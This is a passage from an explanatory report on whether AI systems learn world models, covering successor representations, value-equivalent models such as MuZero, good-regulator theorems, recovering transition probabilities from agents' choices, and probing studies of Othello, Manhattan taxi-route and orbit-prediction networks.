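The same reasoning applies to language models, which learn from text whose writers knew things they left out. A model that generates a confident sentence and then takes it as input may treat it as evidence that the writer knew something. The effect is small when the observations reveal the hidden facts, as a detailed prompt might, and disappears when no hidden facts influenced both the expert's actions and the outcome.

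To prevent it, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows at each step what the right action would have been. The expert must be available throughout training. They found no general way to prevent the problem using recorded demonstrations alone.

### Predictions that hold for one policy

The pneumonia model predicted outcomes under a single way of treating patients. Some systems make such predictions by design. A *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table that gives, for each state s, how often the system can expect to visit every state s̃ if it follows a certain policy π:

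M(s, s̃) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) equals 1 if the system is in s̃ at step t + 1 and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, which is less than 1, makes later visits count for less. To find the value of a state, the system multiplies each entry in its row by the reward R in the corresponding state and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) R(s̃)

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the successor representation with a predictive model, which a system can run forward step by step to answer almost any question about the future if it has enough computing time. A successor representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, so it is fast but less flexible.

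The maze example shows how much the table's entries depend on the policy. For one pair of squares, the entry is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it takes the best route to the goal. Each figure is correct for its own policy. Squares that the best route never passes through have an entry of 0. If a large reward appeared in one of them, an agent using the table for the best route would multiply the reward by 0 and see no reason to go there.

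A successor representation therefore makes a characteristic pattern of errors, which Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) looked for in people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, A–B–C and D–E–F, each ending in a different reward. Suppose C is worth 10 coins and F is worth 1. Participants then see new sequences that begin at the middle pictures, B and E. Finally, they choose whether to start from A or D, neither of which appeared in the new sequences.

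In the *reward revaluation* condition, the rewards swap, so C is worth 1 and F is worth 10. The table still correctly shows that A leads to C and D leads to F. Combined with the new rewards, it gives A a value of 1 and D a value of 10 (ignoring the discount), so a person who relies on it will correctly switch to D.

In the *transition revaluation* condition, the rewards stay the same, but B now leads to F and E to C. The person has just visited B and E, so they update those rows but not the rows for A and D. The row for A still predicts a visit to C, so the person keeps choosing A and gets 1 coin. Someone with a step-by-step model would work out that A now leads to F through B, and would choose D. Someone who had stored only a total value for each starting picture would fail in both conditions.

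Momennejad and colleagues found evidence of this difference in two studies, in which people adapted more readily to changed rewards than to changed sequences. They concluded that human choice relies partly on stored predictions of this kind.

A person with a full step-by-step model would also do worse after a change of sequence if they learned about rewards faster than about sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task and simulated a learner like this alongside two versions of the successor representation. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* found that successor representations explained people's behaviour in a maze less well than models that combine step-by-step planning with stored action values. The evidence that people sometimes plan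 with successor representations is therefore only suggestive, and it may depend on the task.

Whether a successor representation is a world model depends on the version. The table above has no input for the action, so it can only predict what will happen if the system follows its usual policy. Carvalho and colleagues also describe a version, M(s, a, s̃), that predicts future visits if the system takes action a once and then returns to its policy. This version is a world model because it can predict the results of an unusual action, but it covers only a single departure from the policy. If γ is 0, this version counts only the next step and is the same as the transition function.

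Either version can be true or false, and an observer could check by letting the system follow its policy many times, counting the visits and comparing them with the table. When the system changes its policy, the old table remains true of the old policy, but using it to predict the new behaviour will produce errors. A system can reduce this problem by storing tables for several policies and choosing the action that scores highest in any of them. If the tables are accurate and a new task's rewards are a weighted mixture of those in earlier tasks, this method does at least as well as the best stored policy.

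### Encodings made of predictions

A representation is hardest to distinguish from a world model in the case of *predictive state representations*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2001. Such a system stores predictions rather than a description of the present: the probabilities of what it would observe if it carried out certain short sequences of actions, called *tests*. If the system has chosen enough tests, their probabilities determine the probability of every other test, so the list contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

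The pump controller could use a predictive state representation, because an extra 200 rpm adds 10 litres with a clean filter and only 5 with a clogged one. An ordinary controller would store "the filter is clean with probability 0.7". This one would store "adding 200 rpm will raise the gauge reading by 10 with probability 0.7". As long as the gauge works, the two entries carry the same information.

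The stored number meets the three conditions for a representation of the filter, and it is also a prediction about an action. A single internal state can therefore be both a representation and part of a world model.

The distinction is still useful because the controller needs a second component, a rule for revising its list after each action and observation. For a list of tests q, the rule is

P(q | h, a, o) = P(a, o, q | h) / P(a, o | h)

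where h is the history so far. Each term on the right is the probability of the observations in a test, given that the controller carries out the actions in it. In words, the new probability of a test is the old probability of seeing o after a and then passing the test, divided by the old probability of seeing o after a.

Suppose the controller adds 200 rpm and the reading rises by only 5. The filter is clogged, so the probability that another 200 rpm will add 10 litres should drop from 0.7 to 0. If a faulty rule leaves the figure at 0.7, the controller's list was right before the action but is wrong after it. The rule can also be sound while the list it starts from is wrong because of a stuck gauge.

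Predictions of this kind can be checked directly because they concern only actions and readings. An engineer has to open the filter to find out whether it is clogged, but can check the stored prediction by adding 200 rpm and looking at the gauge. Checking whether 0.7 was the right probability takes more than one try. The list must also be estimated from interventions, because estimates from the operators' logs would be confounded.

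### Models that only need to get the value right

A controller that cares only about its score could use a model that is wrong about almost everything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. A planner evaluates a policy π by repeatedly calculating

T[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S') ]

where A is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S' is the next state and v is a function that assigns a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they always produce the same result in this calculation.

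Suppose the pump's filter is equally likely to be clean or clogged, so that adding 200 rpm to a flow of 50 litres gives either 60 or 55. A simpler model always predicts 57.5 litres. The flow is never 57.5, but the average is right, so the two models are equivalent for a controller whose value function is the flow itself. Now suppose the town installs a machine that needs at least 58 litres. The true probability of meeting that need is 1/2, but the simpler model gives 0, so adding this second value function rules the simpler model out.

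Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. With S states, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different value functions, the number of dimensions in which a wrong transition function can still vary is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

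With 10 states, 2 actions and the two policies needed to distinguish the actions, matching 5 value functions leaves up to 100 dimensions of the model free, and matching 10 leaves none. A model used for one purpose can therefore be false in many ways that don't affect that purpose, but it must be true if it has to serve every purpose.

Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because real models have limited capacity. They prove that the usual way of fitting a model to observed transitions can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly notes that conventional methods may model parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

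MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari video games, is the best-known example. It turns what it observes into an internal state, predicts how that state will change after each possible move, and searches through the resulting futures. DeepMind trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not the next screen or board position.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent in practice. The researchers trained 80 copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with the number of steps, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy.

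Across all possible short sequences of actions, MuZero's model made larger errors on those MuZero was less likely to choose. The model was therefore least reliable for unfamiliar actions, which are the ones a planner most needs to evaluate to improve on its current policy.

To test the model alone, He and colleagues removed the learned preferences that normally steer MuZero's search towards familiar moves and replaced its learned estimates of value with random play inside the model. The search still worked to some extent on the pole task, though much less well than a search using the true rules. It failed completely on the spacecraft task and in Breakout. With the preferences restored, the search stayed closer to moves that the model could predict, and He and colleagues confirmed on the pole task that the model's errors were smaller. A later section discusses why a search tends to find such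 errors.

The three tasks were simple and deterministic, and the results may not carry over to later systems that add other training targets. But they show that training a model to be value equivalent doesn't guarantee that it will be. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it discover new plans.

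A model like MuZero's makes predictions about rewards that can be true or false, not just useful. If it predicts that a certain sequence of moves will earn a certain number of points, anyone can play those moves and find that the prediction was wrong. But nobody specified what the model's internal states should correspond to, so a predicted state that looks nothing like the next position on the board is not automatically an error.

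## Whether successful action proves that a system has a world model

MuZero's designers built a model into it, so researchers knew where to look for one. Most animals and many trained networks act successfully even though nobody designed any part of them to predict the results of actions. Some theorists think this success is enough to show that they have a model. They argue that nothing can control a system well without a model of it. Whether they are right depends on what counts as success and as a model.

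### The good regulator theorem

The best-known version of the claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that good control requires making a model, and that a brain must therefore model its surroundings.

In their setup, the system's state s and the regulator's action r together fix an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy

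H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, picks at random between two actions with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always picking the action whose outcome is already more common, so an optimal regulator never does this. If the two actions have the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary and can be removed. Repeating this for every state leaves a regulator that takes exactly one action in each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because it maps each of the system's states to an action.

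That is a very weak sense of "model". A pump controller that never switches the pump on delivers 0 litres every day, so its outcomes have zero entropy. It also assigns one action, "stay off", to every state of the well. By these definitions it is an optimal regulator and a model of the well. Richens and colleagues also object that a policy with one action for all states would qualify.

Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that copied the state to its output could then count as a model without inferring anything.

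Wentworth proposes a fix. Suppose the controller takes measurements in the morning but receives the town's request for that day only at noon. The request might be for the greatest possible flow, the lowest electricity bill or a steady 58 litres. Until noon, the controller has to store some information from the measurements, and it should store as little as possible. If it always makes the best decision, and any difference in what the measurements imply would change the best decision for at least one possible request, then it must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the measurements. If the town always made the same request, the controller could store just the speed to use.

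This is a much better theorem, but it shows that the controller must store a belief about the present, such as "the filter is clogged with probability 0.3", which this report calls a representation. It does not show that the controller also stores a rule for predicting the effects of its actions.

### Feedback and the world as its own model

Control theory has a related result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance, and keeps doing so when details of the machinery change, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

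Suppose a leak takes 5 litres per minute from a pump's output. One controller responds by adding four times the current shortfall. If the shortfall is e, then e = 5 − 4e, so the output settles 1 litre per minute below the target. A second controller keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds flow in proportion to that total. The total stops growing only when the shortfall reaches zero, and by then the extra flow is 5 litres per minute. When nothing is added to the running total, it stays constant, as a steady leak does, and this makes it the copy that the principle requires. If the leak grew steadily, the second controller would always lag behind, and it would need a running total of the running total to catch up.

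The second controller also works with a clogged filter. Each extra 100 rpm then adds less flow, so the total grows for longer, but the shortfall still goes to zero. The controller has no estimate of how much flow 100 rpm will add. It relies only on extra speed raising the flow, but not by so much that its corrections overshoot more and more. The principle therefore requires a model of the disturbance but very little information about the effects of actions.

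The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), proposing that the world is its own best model. If a robot can look at a wall whenever it needs to know where the wall is, it doesn't need a stored map that may be out of date. He thought all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of sensing and acting. Artificial life has many examples of such machines. For example, a cart with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, will steer towards a lamp even though nothing in it looks like a model.

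In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the cart with Conant and Ashby's theorem. By their definition, an agent regulates well if, from at least one starting condition, it and its environment stay forever within a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which conditions its environment may be in, and that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. The proof needs none of the strong assumptions behind the internal model principle.

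However, the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for machines like the cart. They also stress that a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Every successful regulator has a model in this sense, so we learn nothing from finding one beyond the fact that the regulator succeeds. The interesting cases are those in which the beliefs have some detail.

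Brooks's approach works best when a system can correct its mistakes as it goes. Looking at the world again shows what is there now, but not what would follow from an untried action. The recent theorems concern agents that must choose between long courses of action for many different purposes, which is a harder task than the cart's.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned an approximation of the transition function, regardless of the agent's design or training. Their proof gives a procedure for recovering the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

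The argument applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy always gives the same action for the same goal and history. Many real systems don't meet these conditions. For example, a filter may clog where the controller can't detect it, or a motor may burn out permanently, so that the system can't return to its earlier states.

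A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A goal's *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's maximum failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

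Suppose that pressing the start button on a stopped pump starts it with probability 0.7, and that an observer wants to find this figure without touching the pump. The observer gives the controller an either-or goal:

- press start first, and then, over ten test presses, have the pump start at most k times;
- wait first, and then, over ten test presses, have the pump start more than k times.

The controller stops the pump again between presses. It can't influence how many of the ten presses work, so its only real decision is which alternative to attempt. Its first action shows which one it chose. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

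| k | Chance of at most k starts | Chance of more than k starts | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Press start |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Press start |

A perfect controller switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. In general, it switches at the median number of successes, which is close to the number of trials times the probability. The observer recovers the whole transition function by asking about every state, action and next state.

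An imperfect controller can make the switch point less certain. With δ = 0.1, it must still choose correctly in all four rows, because the worse alternative in each row is much less likely than the better one. With δ = 0.5, it may choose either alternative at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8 and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

### How accurate the recovered model must be

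For any n above 1, the theorem limits the error of the recovered probability P̂ to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A series of m trials has depth 2m + 1, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one, so a depth of n = 51 gives 25 trials. With δ = 0.1, the denominator in the error bound is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. For an event with probability 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198 / 45), or about 0.021.

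The second figure is worse in practice, although it looks better, because it is twice the probability itself. Suppose one press of the start button in a hundred trips the fuse. The chance that 25 presses never trip it is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, so "at most 0" is already the better bet. A controller that accounts for the risk of a tripped fuse and one that treats it as zero will therefore give the same answers to every question. To guarantee an error below 0.005 for this event, the controller would have to be competent at goals of depth 881, with 440 presses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent need not learn such low-probability transitions. This gap is important for safety because accidents are often rare.

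Even a perfect transition function leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose the state includes flow and pressure. The function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, but it doesn't show whether the pressure affects the flow or the flow affects the pressure within that step. An agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing this, but if someone alters the pipes, it may need to know. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must learn a causal model.

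Richens and colleagues also prove that this result does not hold for purely short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after the first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal. If pressing start is more likely to get the pump running than waiting is, the agent presses start, whether the chance of success is 0.7 or 0.07. No procedure can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from choices like these. The agent might still have a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

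Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents received between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. All of them failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the average error for goals of depth 50 still fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. However, these agents planned with an explicit model fitted to their experience. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not how well it would work on an agent without an explicit model.

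### Chance, hidden states and uneven competence

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate δ is below 1/2. An agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, so its answers would reveal nothing about whether it has a world model.

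Cifuentes also needs only goals with two simple alternatives, such as "the pump starts r times in a row" or "the pump fails to start once". If the pump starts with probability 0.7, three starts in a row have a 0.343 chance, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of a single failure, but four in a row have only a 0.240 chance. A perfect controller therefore picks the run of starts when r is 3 and the failure when r is 4. Those two choices alone place the probability of a start between about 0.68 and 0.72.

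A stranger result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if all states look the same to it. This seems to imply that a blind agent must know its world in detail. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, so the agent can move at random until all the trials have happened. It may succeed without ever learning that it has. It only needs to get the first choice right, which requires knowing the odds.

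The result could fail if the goals referred to observations instead. In a world where everything looks the same, every policy does equally well at such goals, so an optimal agent needs no model. This matters because a designer can normally reward an agent only for what someone or something observes. A controller trained to produce good gauge readings has goals about observations, and its success would not show that it had learned about the water.

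In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the original assumption of competence at every goal. If an agent achieves one goal at 95 per cent of the best possible rate, then it can achieve that goal three times in a row, returning to the start each time, at no more than 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of the best possible rate for the longer goal. At 14 times in a row, the figure falls below half. Lu and colleagues use this compounding to prove that a non-optimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are long enough.

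This undercuts one of the conclusions of Richens and colleagues, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Unless an agent of this type is already perfect, it can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% at every depth. But this doesn't refute their theorem, which applies to a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

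Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent passes a series of m-trial questions about a transition with a failure rate δ below 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 25 trials and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.055 for an event with probability 0.5, roughly half the earlier figure. For an event with probability 0.01 it gives about 0.025, so rare events are no safer here.

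In a maze of 625 squares, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. A practical drawback of the test is that the examiner must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. The test can therefore confirm that an agent is right about something the examiner knows, but it can't be used to learn something new from the agent.

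When an agent does badly at a set of goals, an examiner needs knowledge beyond its behaviour to tell whether it has a false model of the environment or plans badly with a true one. This is because someone can always construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, if a start button works 70 per cent of the time, a controller that waits when it should press the button seems foolish, but waiting would be sensible under a model in which the button hardly ever works.

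### Whether the agent uses the recovered model

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but does not prove that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. This limit is the main objection to reading the theorem as a claim about how minds or machines work.

A controller could consist of only a table of eleven entries, giving the right first action for each k from 0 to 10. An observer can calculate the figure 0.7 from the table, but the controller never computes with that figure and could not use it to answer a question about a run of three starts. By the definition used here, the figure becomes a world model when the observer uses it to predict what the button will do. Until then it is only information in the table, like the unused log of gauge readings.

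The theorem doesn't show that a table of answers would be too large, because its proof uses a small number of goals, for which a table may be enough. A defender can reply that the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could list them all, so a general agent that handles them must compute its answers from something smaller, most obviously the transition function. This is plausible, but this reply depends on a further assumption, such as Wentworth's condition that storage is limited, and even then the agent might use some other compact method.

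The theorem also does not settle whether an agent's own model is true. The recovered probabilities are close to the real ones because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that one could assume instead that the agent acts competently by its own model. The same procedure would then recover that model to within the same error bound, however false the model was. A controller whose model gave the button a 40 per cent chance of working would switch at k = 4, and the observer would recover an estimate of that figure even if the pump's button really worked more or less often.

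Overwriting an internal state, as with the stored flow reading, can show whether an agent uses a model. If a controller computes its answers from a stored 0.7, changing that number would shift all of them, whereas an engineer would have to change the answers in a table one by one. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly to the change must already have a causal model. That would be a fault in a proof, but in an experiment the agent may or may not respond correctly. Researchers have run similar experiments on networks trained to predict sequences, such as the moves of a board game.

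## Networks that encode the state but get its consequences wrong

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million games of random but legal play. The network learned to predict a legal next move from only the names of squares, such as C4, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

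After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves in Othello, and its error rate on games that do open there was still only 0.02 per cent.

### A board inside the network

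Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the activations encoded the board. Linear probes got the contents of a square (black, white or empty) wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but a nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A nonlinear probe can compute much of the answer itself, but the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25 per cent on an untrained network, so training had added most of the information.

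They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, and let the network continue. If the network uses its encoding of the board, its predictions should fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edit worked even on boards that no legal game could produce. The encoding is therefore a representation in the full sense, because an edit can make it false and the network then makes the predictions that the false board implies.

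Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would need opposite weights on odd and even turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This worked as well as the earlier, more elaborate edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, and concluded that all of them had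 learned the layout of the board.

The board code doesn't explain everything the network does, though. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer in which a probe could recover all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer in which the top predictions were all legal. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the predictions were often all legal in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could recover the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. It still uses the board code in these late positions, because editing the code continued to change its predictions.

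### A bag of heuristics

The network computes the board from a list of moves. A person would do this by starting with the opening position and updating it after each move, but the network can't go one move at a time because it has only eight layers and a game can have up to 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many local rules instead. For example, if the opponent plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule misfires if B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. Other rules detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the layers detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

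The best guess in the report was that the network had learned only a "bag of independent heuristics", although the evidence could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact method. A reader who commented on the report questioned this contrast. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs through many local checks, and if a network performed the same checks all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the distinction depends on whether a short description could generate all the rules.

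This objection is fair, so finding local rules doesn't show that a model is false. Together, the rules may give the right answer for every board, or they may fail on rare ones. The interim report suggested that rare cases might explain the network's remaining illegal moves, but this had not yet been checked.

Some game-playing networks use more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They found that its network encodes the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on this encoding. This is closer to a world model than a representation of the Othello board is, because it concerns what will follow from a move.

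### Why legal next moves are a weak test

A network can get almost every next move right with no information about the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal as long as its column has room. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will propose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, although it ignores all previous moves.

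Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has room for three more discs on one board and four on the other. Every column is open on both boards, so the same next moves are legal. Four consecutive moves in the first column are legal only on the board with room for four, but the program allows them on both.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, says that this works in general. In a system with finitely many states and no redundant ones, any two states differ in at least one sequence of moves that is possible from one but not from the other. The sequence may be long, so a good test has to look many moves ahead. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

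- *Compression* takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the sequences that separate them.

A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every step in it a probability above 0.01. In the compression test, a pair of histories scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The distinction test has two scores. *Recall* is the share of the true separating sequences that the network also treats as separating, and *precision* is the share of the network's separating sequences that do separate the states. The program that always answers 1/7 has a recall of 0.

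### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that gave driving directions. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "north" or "southeast". The state is the current intersection and the destination. Predicting which turns can follow a given turn amounts to predicting where that turn leads, so planning a route with such a network would mean using it as a world model.

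One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
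| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The first network does well by the usual standards. It found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of trips that were not in its training data, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time. The compression tests compared pairs of histories that led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the same continuations should be allowed after both. In nine out of ten of these tests, the network allowed some continuation after one history that it ruled out after the other.

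For the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. A route to the destination always remained. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The training routes averaged just under 40 turns, and a trip of that length has about a 68 per cent chance of meeting no detour. A single detour therefore seems usually to have been enough to make a route invalid.

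They also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors might have produced such a map even from a sound model, so they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real one.

The shortest-route networks learned to predict what an efficient driver would do, so a low probability for a legal turn didn't necessarily mean that the street was missing from what they had learned. Their low distinction recall is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty map. This doesn't explain their poor compression score, because the best way to a destination from a given corner doesn't depend on how the driver got there. Unlike Li and colleagues, who overwrote the encoded Othello board, Vafa and colleagues didn't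 overwrite the encoded intersection, so the network may have encoded the right location but made little use of it.

The random-walk network was much better at recovering from detours, though it still failed half the compression tests. The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of data. The random-walk network was much larger than the first network and had far more data, but the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large, had more than ten times as many routes as the first, and did no better than the first. Random walks include turns that no efficient driver would take, and the ways to continue after them. Shortest routes leave these out, just as the pump operators' logs had no examples of the pump running fast when demand was low.

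Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, using two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on championship games failed most of the compression and distinction tests and began making illegal moves as soon as it faced detours. The network trained on random games passed the tests and continued to play legally.

### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

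F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters, or adjustable weights, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

To see what the predictions were based on, they used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. They created a small set of examples whose answers depended only on the true state, here the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained the network a little further on these examples and recorded its answers to new cases, repeating the process with 100 such sets. A network that worked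 from the true state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, they gave a simple program the true state and had it copy the answers from the two most similar known cases. The same search on that program's answers found the correct law every time.

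The network doesn't necessarily calculate the nested cosines in these strange formulas, because a formula search will find something to fit any set of poor predictions. But the search would have found the correct law if the predictions had followed it, as it did for the comparison program.

Unlike in the pump case, the network's forecasts were right. Predicting where a planet in an undisturbed orbit will be next month doesn't require knowing the force, but steering a spacecraft does, because the force determines what happens after the engine fires. The network had learned to make accurate observational predictions without learning the force, which it would need to predict the effects of interventions.

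Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It had recovered as much of the state as its original task needed. In the inductive bias probe, networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

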